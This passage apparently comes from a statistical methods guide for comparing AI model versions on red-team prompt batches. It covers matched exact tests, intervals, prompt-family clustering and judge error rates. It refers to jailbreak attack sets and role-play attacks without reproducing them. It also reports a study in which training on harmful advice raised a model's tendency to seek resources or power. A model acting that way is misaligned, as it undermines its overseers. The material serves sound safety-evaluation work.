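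One test can serve for both odds ratios because φ = 1 and ψ = 1 are equivalent under either a common φ or random sampling of prompts. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, distinguish a "population-averaged" model of the overall rates from a "subject-specific" model of each pair. The two models do not need separate tests because the test statistic is algebraically the same. *On hazard ratio estimators by proportional hazards models in matched-pair cohort studies* also treats tests of the two hypotheses as interchangeable, although the odds ratios differ.

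A matched interval entirely below 1 supports the claim that the new version's flag rate is lower, but its limits do not apply to the batch-wide odds ratio, ψ. A reader who mistook φ = 0.17 for ψ and applied it to the old version's 9% flag rate would expect a new rate of 1.6%, but the observed rate was 4%. A developer who publishes φ should therefore print both flag rates beside it.

Publishing all three also lets readers reconstruct the matched table, as *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* points out. If k prompts defeated both versions, then (8 − k)/(18 − k) must equal 1/6, which gives k = 6. The other cells follow by subtraction.

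#### A matched interval for the difference

The observed difference in flag rates is (2 − 12)/200, a fall of 5 percentage points. Only the discordant prompts affect the numerator, but the concordant ones still count in the denominator.

Multiplying the limits for 2θ − 1 by the observed share of discordant prompts, here 7%, gives an apparently exact interval. In the running example, it runs from a fall of 1.0 points to a fall of 6.8. The method treats the share of discordant prompts as known, though it could differ in another batch. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that the method has poor coverage and can be effectively one-sided. For example, in the bottom row of the overlap table, with 0 prompts against 10, the interval runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a fall of 5.0. The estimate is also 5.0, so the interval excludes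 any fall larger than the one observed.

A better choice is the adjusted interval that Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed. It adds one imaginary prompt to each of the discordant counts before applying the usual large-sample formula. If b is the number of prompts on which only the new version failed, c the number on which only the old one did, and N the size of the batch, then

q₁ = (b + 1)/(N + 2) and q₀ = (c + 1)/(N + 2)

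interval = q₁ − q₀ ± 1.96 √{[q₁ + q₀ − (q₁ − q₀)²] ÷ (N + 2)}

For the running example, q₁ is 3/202 and q₀ is 13/202, and the Bonett–Price interval is a fall of between 1.1 and 8.8 points. The unmatched melded interval for the same difference ran from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of 0.3. The Bonett–Price interval has no strict coverage guarantee, but simulations support it.

### How conservative the matched test is

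The exact matched test has the same weakness as Fisher's, often to a greater degree, because it depends on so few prompts. If all d discordant prompts go the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵈ, which is 0.0625 for five prompts and 0.031 for six. A batch with five or fewer discordant prompts therefore cannot produce a 95% matched interval that excludes 1, however many prompts it contains in total.

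With 14 discordant prompts, the 95% interval excludes an odds ratio of 1 if 2 or fewer favor one version and the rest favor the other. This happens 1.3% of the time when the two versions are equally likely to fail. A cutoff of 3 would raise the error rate to 5.7%, above the 5% limit, so the cutoff has to be 2, and the actual error rate is about a quarter of the limit.

Fagerland and colleagues calculated the exact error rates of several matched tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal level of 5%, the exact test gave a false positive 2.0% of the time on average and never more than 3.7%. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 4.95%, although it isn't guaranteed to stay within the nominal level in general. McNemar's original large-sample test exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

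Mid-p did well overall even though its error rate is 5.7% when there are exactly 14 discordant prompts, because it then rejects at 3 against 11. The number of discordant prompts varies from batch to batch, so the overall error rate is an average over all the possible numbers, and mid-p is conservative at many of the others.

Fagerland and colleagues conclude that nobody should ever report the exact conditional test. In one of their examples, a study of 21 children, a lung complication appeared in 7 after a transplant and disappeared in 1. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. Their advice seems too sweeping for a safety claim that others may contest, where a proven bound is useful, but it is a good reason to report the mid-p result as well. For the running example, the mid-p value is 0.007 and the mid-p interval for φ is 0.025 to 0.66, so the conclusion is the same.

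#### Simulations on small model evaluations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests these methods on data that resemble model evaluations. It also introduces evalstats, a Python package that automatically chooses a method for small test sets. For matched pass-or-fail results, the simulations used random samples from real benchmark results and artificial data with pass rates from 2% to 98%, including very lopsided disagreements. To remove any true difference between the two models from the real data, Arawjo chose at random, for each item, whether to swap their scores.

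| | False positives, artificial data | Power, artificial data | False positives, real data | Power, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 1.0% | 28.4% | 1.7% | 29.0% |
| Mid-p McNemar | 1.9% | 33.2% | 3.2% | 33.5% |

The sample sizes ran from 20 to 100 items, and power is the share of real differences that the test detected. The mid-p test's highest false-positive rate in any one setting was 8.7%, compared with Fagerland and colleagues' maximum of 4.95%. Much of the excess is probably simulation noise. Each setting had only 300 repetitions, and even the exact test, whose true rate cannot exceed 5%, reached 6.3% in one setting.

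Arawjo studied intervals for the difference in pass rates rather than for φ. The results are a strong reason not to use the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the items and recalculates the difference. On artificial binary data, its nominal 95% interval contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. A small sample may contain no discordant items, in which case every resample gives a difference of exactly zero and the interval shrinks to a point.

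The Bonett–Price interval had average coverage of 97.9% on the artificial data and at least 90% in every setting. May and Johnson's method gave narrower intervals with average coverage of 96.2%, but its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case, so Arawjo rejected it. The matched Bayesian interval from Bowyer and colleagues had coverage similar to Bonett–Price, with an average of 97.4% and a minimum of 89%. A Bayesian interval that ignored the pairing was about 20% wider than Bonett–Price on average.

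Arawjo's package uses mid-p for the p-value and Bonett–Price for the interval. A signed-rank test detected slightly more real differences than mid-p, but disagreed with the Bonett–Price interval about three times as often. Mid-p is a sensible trade-off for a developer who wants the p-value and the interval to agree. The two will still sometimes conflict, because the Bonett–Price interval is not an inversion of the mid-p test.

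### Several outputs per prompt

The exact method also works when a developer collects several outputs per version on each prompt. Each prompt becomes a stratum with its own 2×2 table. Given the total number of flags on a prompt, the number from the new version follows the noncentral hypergeometric distribution with odds ratio φ.

Suppose each version gives five outputs on one prompt, and the judge flags one from the new version and three from the old. With four flags in total, the weights C(5, x) C(5, 4 − x) are 5, 50, 100, 50 and 5 for x from 0 to 4, which add up to 210. If φ = 1, the new version has at most one of the four flags with probability 55/210, or 0.262. The exact 95% interval for this prompt alone runs from 0.0026 to 4.59.

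One prompt says very little, so the next step is to combine them. On a second prompt, suppose that the judge flags one of the old version's five outputs and none of the new version's. Its weights are 5 and 5. To find the weights for the total number of new-version flags on both prompts, we multiply the two polynomials:

(5 + 50φ + 100φ² + 50φ³ + 5φ⁴)(5 + 5φ) = 25 + 275φ + 750φ² + 750φ³ + 275φ⁴ + 25φ⁵

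The new version has one flag in total. At φ = 1, the probability of one or fewer flags is (25 + 275)/2,100, or 0.143. Solving the usual tail equations with the new weights gives an interval from 0.0023 to 2.44, so adding the second prompt almost halves the upper limit.

With K prompts we multiply K polynomials. If Cₜ is the coefficient of φᵗ in the product, and T is the new version's flags over all prompts, then given each prompt's total,

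P(T = t) = Cₜφᵗ ÷ Σᵤ Cᵤφᵘ

When each version gives a single output, every discordant prompt contributes the factor 1 + φ. The product for fourteen discordant prompts is (1 + φ)¹⁴, which has binomial coefficients, so the result is again the matched interval. R computes the general version using `mantelhaen.test` with `exact = TRUE`.

#### Narrower intervals with the same guarantee

Unlike in a single table, many different patterns across combined prompts can produce the same total T, and some are less probable than others. Kim and Agresti (1995), in *Improved Exact Inference About Conditional Association in Three-Way Contingency Tables*, use the patterns' probabilities to break ties. The ordinary tail probability includes every pattern with the observed total. Their modified version includes only those no more probable than the observed pattern, plus all patterns with a more extreme total.

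They illustrate this with an experiment on infected rabbits, which received penicillin either immediately or after an hour and a half, at one of five dose levels. Every rabbit died at the lowest dose and every rabbit survived at the highest, so only the three middle levels contribute to the interval. The ordinary exact interval for the common odds ratio is 1.08 to 531.5, and the modified one is 2.08 to 67.4. Both guarantee at least 95% coverage.

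Their other example has 18 strata, one for each day of a study of crying babies. Each day had one treated baby and five to nine untreated ones. The modification narrows the interval from 0.86–21.4 to 1.04–14.9, which excludes 1. A developer would have data of this shape after comparing one new output per prompt with several stored outputs from the old version.

Like the ordinary interval, the modified interval limits the error to 2.5% on each side, so it can also support a claim that the new version is safer. Kim and Agresti prefer to invert a single two-sided test, which tends to give shorter intervals but doesn't guarantee the 2.5% limit on each side. With one output per version, breaking ties makes no difference, because all patterns of discordant prompts with the same total are equally probable. Inverting a two-sided test can still shorten the interval in this case, and in the running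 example it raises the lower limit for φ from 0.018 to 0.027.

#### Repeated outputs are not extra prompts

Treating five outputs per version on 200 prompts as 1,000 matched pairs would be a serious mistake. Kübler and colleagues give an extreme case in which every repetition produces the same verdicts. In the running example, the discordant pairs would then go from 2 against 12 to 10 against 60, and the p-value would fall from 0.013 to less than one in a billion, although the repetitions had added no information about other prompts.

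The stratified interval handles repetitions correctly only if φ is the same for every prompt and the outputs vary independently on each prompt. If verdicts rarely change between repetitions, repeating a prompt mainly shows that it has its own fixed result, and a common φ is implausible. The interval can then become very narrow while providing little information about prompts outside the batch.

For a claim about a population of prompts, Kübler and colleagues recommend first averaging the repetitions for each prompt. The developer subtracts the old version's share of flagged outputs from the new version's for each prompt. A permutation test then randomly reverses the signs of these differences many times and counts how often their average is at least as extreme as the observed average. The sample size remains 200 prompts, however many outputs each prompt has. With one output per version for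 each prompt, this test gives the same result as the exact matched test, apart from simulation error.

#### Testing whether the odds ratio is the same everywhere

Several outputs per prompt make it possible to check the assumption of a common φ. The best-known check is the Breslow–Day test. It estimates a common odds ratio and calculates how many flags the new version should have in each stratum if that estimate applied everywhere. It then squares each difference between the observed and expected counts, divides by the variance, and adds up the results. A large sum suggests that the odds ratio varies between strata.

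*An accurate test for homogeneity of odds ratios based on Cochran's Q-statistic* confirmed in simulations that this was often the best of the earlier tests. But *Comparison of three tests of homogeneity of odds ratios in multicenter trials* notes that the test's reference distribution assumes a large sample in every table. Five outputs per version on each prompt are far too few to meet that assumption.

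Marvin Zelen's exact test avoids that problem by also conditioning on T. Once T is fixed, φ cancels, and the probability of each pattern depends only on the weights. In the two-prompt example, the new version's single flag could have come from the first prompt, with weight 50 × 5 = 250, or from the second, with weight 5 × 5 = 25. Under a common φ, the first pattern therefore has probability 250/275, or 0.91, and the second has probability 0.09. The developer observed the first, more probable pattern, so the test gives no evidence against a common φ.

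With one output per version, a developer can't test whether φ differs between individual prompts, but can test whether it differs between groups of them. Suppose that 5 of the 14 discordant prompts used role-play, including both on which only the new version failed. If φ were the same for role-play and for other attacks, both would fall among those 5 with probability 10/91, or 0.11. This is the most lopsided result possible in that direction, and it still isn't significant. A test on a small batch can easily miss large differences in φ, so a failure to reject a common φ is weak support for it.

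### A large-scale use: detecting degraded models

Kübler and colleagues applied the exact matched test to a closely related problem, checking whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. Developers often compress a model to make it run faster, for instance by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The original and compressed models answer the same questions, and the discordant questions are those that only one of them answers correctly.

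They tested variants of several open models, mostly on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Their test is one-sided because they wanted to detect only a loss of accuracy. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Variant | Only the variant wrong | Only the original wrong | Discordant | Change in accuracy | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
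| 8-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 points | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The two 8-bit variants changed almost the same number of verdicts, but the changes cancelled out in one and went mostly in the wrong direction in the other. Even running the same model twice changed 331 verdicts. The share of discordant prompts is therefore a poor measure of harm, though some earlier work proposed it.

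The variant with 8-bit attention memory also shows how much matching reduces the standard error. If we treat the variant's results and the original's as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.44 points, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.07. With matching, the standard error is 0.19 points. In terms of φ, the odds of a wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.19, with a large-sample 95% interval of 1.10 to 1.29.

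Kübler and colleagues report that their method can detect losses as small as 0.3 points. That claim rests on a 70-billion-parameter model with 453 questions against 395 and a p-value of 0.025. They ran three tests on each variant and counted a loss if any p-value was below 0.05, which could allow a false-positive rate of up to 15%. Correcting for the three tests raises the p-value from 0.025 to 0.075, so the evidence for the smallest loss is weaker than they suggest. The evidence for the larger losses is very strong.

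#### Prompts that never flip

Because concordant questions contribute nothing to the test, Kübler and colleagues tried removing those that were unlikely to become discordant. They ran the original Llama model ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. They then removed the 5,604 questions on which the verdict was the same in all ten runs. The remaining questions included 2,116 of the 2,472 discordant questions for the 4-bit variant and 1,662 of the 1,864 for the variant with 8-bit attention memory. They report that 6,807 questions remained, although subtracting 5,604 from 12,032 leaves 6,428. By either count, the reduced set contained a little over half of all the questions and 86% to 89% of the discordant ones.

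Trimming a red-team batch in the same way could bias a safety comparison. A developer might consider it to save money, since neither version failed on 180 of the 200 prompts in the running example. But if the old version never fails on a prompt, the prompt can become discordant only when the new version fails on it. Most prompts that never flip in a red-team batch are probably like this, so removing them would mainly remove chances to catch the new version doing worse. Trimming would also raise both flag rates and change ψ, because the remaining prompts would be harder to resist than the original batch.

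## Prompts that resemble one another

Testers usually build a batch of 200 adversarial prompts from prompt families, which are groups of prompts that share a template, topic or attack method. For example, a tester may find a role-play wording that works and apply it to ten forbidden requests. A script can fill one template with the names of different chemicals, and a language model can paraphrase a single request many times. Prompts in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that benchmarks usually come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so the number of prompts overstates the amount of information.

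Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for families of similarly worded prompts in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. They converted each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated a statistic that is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. Four sets of attacks from Garak, an automated attack tool, scored between 0.73 and 0.88, and three parts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, scored between 0.61 and 0.66. When a developer compares two versions, however, similar wording is only indirect evidence that the update changes the answers to similar prompts in the same way.

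### What matching removes

Matching removes any difficulty that a family's prompts share, just as it removes a single prompt's difficulty.

In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth only about 407 independent ones for estimating a single rate. The study did not correct for this correlation when comparing models, because every model had answered every prompt and the correction would have gone in the wrong direction. This reasoning holds if the prompts differ only in difficulty.

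But matching doesn't remove the effect of a change that works on one family of prompts and fails on another. Suppose developers train the new version to recognise role-play, and it now resists all ten role-play prompts but does no better on prompts in other languages. The ten improvements are one improvement counted ten times, and they give little information about how the new version will handle an attack method outside the batch.

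An update can change some kinds of behaviour much more than others. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on subtly harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise, but it fell by about 18 points on questions about whether the model would seek extra resources or power for itself. In a later run with new questions, the fall on that kind of behaviour was 12 points, still far more than the overall change.

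### Where the matched test remains valid

The matched test needs no correction for families if the hypothesis is that the update changed nothing on any prompt, because a discordant prompt is then equally likely to differ in either direction, whatever its family.

If the outputs are sampled independently, so are the directions of the discordant prompts. Ten paraphrases with a flag probability near 50% will produce many discordant prompts, but nothing makes them favour the same version. The p-value of 0.013 in the running example is valid for this hypothesis even if all 200 prompts come from one family. For the same reason, the matched interval keeps its coverage if the within-prompt odds ratio φ is the same for every prompt.

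Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the versions differ on some prompts in the batch. To claim that the new version is safer against prompts of this kind, a developer needs an interval for the average change over a population of them. That calculation treats the 200 prompts as independent draws, but the developer drew a smaller number of families, each of which supplied several prompts. If the update affects families differently, the interval will be too narrow.

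### The design effect

To see how much too narrow, give each prompt a difference D. It is −1 if the judge flagged only the old version, +1 if it flagged only the new one, and 0 otherwise. The average of D over the batch is the change in the flag rate. Let σ² be the variance of D, let every family have m prompts, and let ρ be the correlation between the differences for two prompts in the same family. The total for one family contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ², so for n prompts in all

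Var(average of D) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With 20 families of ten prompts and ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 prompts give about as much information as 200/3.7, or 54, independent ones. The standard error is 1.92 times as large as it would be if the prompts were independent. A nominal 95% interval that ignores families covers the true value only about 69% of the time.

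| Families | Prompts in each | Total prompts | Design effect at ρ = 0.3 | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 91 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.7 | 60 |

Adding ten more prompts to each of the 20 families doubles the batch but raises its effective sample size only from 54 independent prompts to 60. With 20 families at this correlation, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many paraphrases the developer adds.

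The relevant ρ is the correlation of the differences between versions, which can be far smaller than the correlation of one version's verdicts. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. For single models, the correlation within a rule was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, which widened the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. Because the models answered the same questions, this wider margin doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that three leading models within a point of each other can't be separated. If the models fail on the same rules, much of that correlation will cancel in the differences.

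Kaplan's data show how the design effect for differences behaves. The main experiments used 30 questions on self-interest, each in six paraphrases, and compared models trained on varying shares of harmful advice with a model trained only on correct advice. The table is sorted by the size of the change.

| Model and share of harmful training data | Change in acceptable answers (points) | Design effect |
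|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 100% | −12.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama, 75% | −18.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 75% | −30.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama, 100% | −30.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 100% | −42.9 | 3.0 |

When an update changed almost nothing, the paraphrases behaved like independent prompts. The design effect rose with every larger change, presumably because some questions changed far more than others. This fits the argument that shared difficulty cancels out but uneven change does not. It also means that a developer can't apply the design effect from a small change to a large one.

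Kaur warns against dividing the counts by the design effect and putting the results into an exact formula, because an exact binomial interval requires a whole number of independent trials. In the running example, the division would turn 2 against 12 discordant prompts into about 0.5 against 3.2. Kaur recommends publishing the exact interval for the original counts next to one from a method that models the dependence directly.

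### Fourteen discordant prompts from four families

The running example can look very different once the developer knows which families the prompts came from. Suppose the batch has 20 families of ten prompts each. The 12 prompts on which only the old version failed come from three families, four from each, and the 2 on which only the new version failed come from a fourth. The other 16 families have no discordant prompts.

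A sign test on families counts one result per family. The new version does better in three families and the old version in one. If each version were equally likely to do better in each family, a split at least as lopsided as 3 to 1 would have probability 10/16, so the p-value is 0.625, compared with 0.013 for the matched test on prompts.

The sign test that gives 0.625 tests the hypothesis that the update makes as many families worse as better in the population from which the developer drew the families. The test leaves out families with no net change, and it gives a family with one changed prompt as much weight as a family with ten.

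The two p-values are compatible. There is strong evidence that the update changed the model's behaviour on some of these 200 prompts, and almost no evidence about how the new version will do on other attack families. The sign test's p-value of 0.625 is not evidence that the update failed, because with only four informative families the test could not have given a p-value below 0.125 even if all four had favoured the new version.

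### Methods that use whole families

#### Cluster-robust standard errors

In 2024, Miller brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into language-model evaluation. The formula for a paired comparison subtracts the batch's average difference from each prompt's difference and adds up the results within each family. It then squares the family totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If the deviations within a family mostly have the same sign, they accumulate before the squaring and the standard error grows. The developer doesn't need to know ρ, and the families can differ in size.

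Miller's examples are reading tests with several questions per passage and a mathematics test that has each problem in several languages. For single Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was between 1.10 and 3.05 times the ordinary one.

In the four-family case, the clustered standard error of the change in flag rate is 3.4 percentage points instead of 1.8, a design effect of about 3.5. The 95% interval for the 5-point fall widens from between falls of 8.6 and 1.4 points to between a fall of 11.7 points and a rise of 1.7.

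The same method gives an interval for the batch-wide odds ratio ψ, but that interval depends on which families the six prompts that defeated both versions belong to. If they come from six further families, the large-sample interval widens from 0.22–0.80 to about 0.15–1.18, which is close to the total-flags interval of 0.155–1.051. The total-flags interval ignores the matching, which makes it too wide, and also ignores the families, which makes it too narrow. These errors roughly cancel here but may not in another batch.

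Clustered standard errors need many families because they estimate the variation between families from the families themselves. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 840 trials on 20 items and used cluster-robust regression only as a check. The plan is to make that regression the main analysis once there are 480 items. The four-family case has 20 families, but 16 of them show no change, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the other four.

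Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated questions from a single model. They drew an overall success rate, then a separate rate for each cluster of questions, and then the individual answers. The correlation within clusters varied between simulations, with a high average of about 0.6. With few questions, the ordinary and the clustered normal-theory intervals both had coverage below their nominal levels. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

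#### Resampling whole families

A cluster bootstrap draws whole families of related prompts at random with replacement. Resampling individual outputs instead would treat related results as independent. In *Who Gets Named*, that mistake made the intervals about a third too narrow. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a Python package that resamples whole clusters.

This method also needs many families. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, warn that one common version is valid only when there are many clusters, and many medical trials have too few. In the four-family case, nearly a third of the resamples would leave out the only family where the new version did worse.

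Economists with few clusters often use the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster and randomly flips the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together. But according to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the only known analysis of this method with a small, fixed number of clusters appears to require the clusters to be fairly similar. Prompt families that respond differently to an update may well not be similar enough.

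#### Family-level randomisation tests

Kübler and colleagues use a sign-reversal test for repeated outputs. A family-level randomisation test works the same way, but it reverses the sign of each family's total change instead of each prompt's average difference. With few families, the test covers every combination of signs. Unlike the sign test, it uses the size of each family's change. In the four-family case, the totals are −4, −4, −4 and +2, which add up to −10. Of the 16 combinations of signs, 4 give a total of 10 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 0.25.

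The test is exact with any number of families if the developer drew them independently and a family's total is as likely to be +k as −k for every k. This symmetry is a stronger hypothesis than an average change of zero. For instance, if an update slightly improved most families and made a few much worse, the average change could be zero, but the totals would not be symmetric.

*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses Durkalski and colleagues' version of McNemar's test for clustered pairs, a large-sample relative of the exact test. For families of equal size, the statistic is the square of the overall change divided by the sum of the squared family totals. Here it is 100/52, or 1.92, with a p-value of 0.17. If four families had changed by the same amount in the same direction, the statistic would be 4 and the p-value 0.046, while the exact test would give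 0.125. The approximation can therefore produce a significant result from four families when the exact test cannot.

The exact test needs at least six families with a net change to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, just as the matched test needs at least six discordant prompts. Chandrahas's package tries every combination of signs for up to 12 items. By default it treats each prompt as an item, so the developer has to enter one total per family.

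#### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model gives each family its own rate, assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, and estimates the spread of that distribution. The method did well in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, including when the true success rates came from a different distribution than the model's prior. But the simulations always drew the spread between clusters from the distribution that the model assumed. The prior for that spread matters most when there are few families, because the data then provide little information about it, and the simulations did not test what happens when this prior is wrong. They also covered only one model at a time, and the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired comparisons doesn't include clusters.

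For a comparison, the statistical model must let the effect of the update vary between families. The Bayesian check in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence* gives each item its own baseline, which allows for differences in difficulty but not in the effect. Such a model assumes a common φ, as the matched interval does, so both will understate the uncertainty about new families.

Llewellyn and colleagues' model groups prompts by their embeddings, so the developer doesn't have to label the families. It treats the number of groups as unknown. They tested it on four Garak attack sets and two small, older models, running each combination 25 times. Assuming that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, they estimated that the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their model reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%.

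Its intervals need careful interpretation, however. On one attack set, the usual interval for the success rate was 0.22 to 0.40, while the model's was 0.24 to 0.28. Correcting for related prompts would normally widen an interval. This one narrowed because the model averages over the groups in the batch and doesn't account for sampling those groups from a larger population. The model also gives every group equal weight, so a large family counts no more than a single unusual prompt, which changes the quantity being estimated. Embeddings may also miss families that share an attack method but not a subject.

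#### Choosing among them

None of these methods gives an odds ratio for a population of families with the strict guarantee of the matched interval. One way to recover that guarantee is to pick one prompt at random from each family before seeing any output, and calculate the matched interval from those prompts alone. In the four-family case this would leave 20 prompts, and probably only one or two would be discordant, so the interval would be too wide to be useful.

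If dozens of families show a change, clustered standard errors or a cluster bootstrap should work well. If fewer do, the family-level randomisation test seems safest, reported with a table of each family's discordant prompts to show how widely the improvement is spread. A developer with only four such families needs more, because no method can compensate for having so few.

### Comparing a model with itself

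A developer can check much of this method by running one version twice and analysing the results as if they came from two versions. The true change is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero only about 5% of the time.

Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings, using intervals that resampled whole questions with all their paraphrases. The interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons for self-interest, 1 of 40 for accepting human oversight, and none of 40 for harmful requests, which had no paraphrases. These results are reassuring but not very precise, because a procedure with a true error rate of 10% would produce two or fewer errors in 40 independent comparisons about 22% of the time.

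Comparing a model with itself is a good way to reveal problems with the judge or the servers. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different server instances, its scores differed by up to about 3 percentage points, as much as some real updates might change them. Apart from the model version, the two runs in a self-comparison should therefore differ in the same ways as the runs of the old and new versions will. If those will use different servers, the self-comparison should too.

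But comparing a model with itself can't show whether an interval allows properly for families. The model doesn't change on any prompt, and under that hypothesis the ordinary matched test is valid however closely the prompts resemble one another. An analysis that ignored families would therefore pass this check, but its intervals would be far too narrow for an update that fixed three attack methods and weakened the model against a fourth.

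## Errors in flagging and in the choice of prompts

An exact interval accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in outputs and prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this from mismeasurement, which would make an attack success rate wrong even in an infinitely large batch. When there is mismeasurement, adding prompts only narrows the interval around the wrong value, so a large biased batch can mislead more than a small one.

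### How judge errors change the flag rate

Let α be the probability that a version's output is truly harmful under the developer's policy. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

expected flag rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

If the judge has the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) on both versions, the expected difference in flag rates is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. This factor is positive for any judge better than chance, so the errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it. When the versions are equally harmful, their expected flag rates are also equal, so a test for no change keeps its guaranteed limit on the type I error rate. But the interval for the odds ratio ψ tends to lie too close to 1.

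Flagging errors can distort the comparison much more when their rates differ between versions. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems produce harm half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each system's outputs, yet the expected flag rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. With 400 outputs from each, the expected counts are 184 and 240, and the exact interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.3 to 2.4, which excludes 1 even though the two systems are equally safe.

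The table below adds three cases with rare harm. Each pair of figures gives the old version first.

| Case | True harm rates | TPR | FPR | Expected flag rates | True odds ratio | Odds ratio from flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, different errors | 50%, 50% | 0.76, 0.90 | 16%, 30% | 46%, 60% | 1 | 1.76 |
| More false flags on the new version | 2%, 2% | 0.9, 0.9 | 1%, 4% | 2.8%, 5.7% | 1 | 2.12 |
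| More missed harm on the new version | 2%, 2% | 0.9, 0.6 | 1%, 1% | 2.8%, 2.2% | 1 | 0.78 |
| Same errors, harm halved | 4%, 2% | 0.9, 0.9 | 4%, 4% | 7.4%, 5.7% | 0.49 | 0.75 |

False flags matter most when harm is rare, because nearly all outputs are then harmless and could be falsely flagged. In the second row, a rise in the FPR from 1% to 4% more than doubles the apparent odds of harm. With 1,000 outputs per version, the expected counts of flagged outputs would be 28 and 57, a large enough difference for the exact interval to exclude 1. In the last row, harm halves but appears to fall by only about a quarter.

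An update can easily change the judge's error rates by changing how the model writes. A new version that replaces flat refusals with long, safe explanations gives the judge more text to misread. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for harm, but rarely made this mistake on other models. They also cite a case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put the success rate of one attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

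### How large the errors are

Published error rates vary widely. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen group of judges missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, the judges would flag about 39% of responses from a version that produced harm 2% of the time. The benchmark compares every system with a fixed reference under the same judges, which should remove some of the shared error, but it says the errors may not cancel evenly.

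Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked the automated judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* against human labels for 600 responses from four models. The judge flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. Its miss rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), and Timm and colleagues conclude that judge error does not affect their comparisons between models. But the final labels contained no harmful responses from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the judge's miss rate for those two is unknown. The estimates of false-flag rates are also imprecise. The 95% interval is 0 to 3.7% for Opus 4.7 and 1.8% to 11.2% for Gemini, so a gap between their rates like the one in the table's second row is possible.

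These final error rates may be a little low, because Timm and colleagues had people reread only the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. Eighteen labels changed. Rereading only disagreements can lower the judge's measured error rates but cannot raise them.

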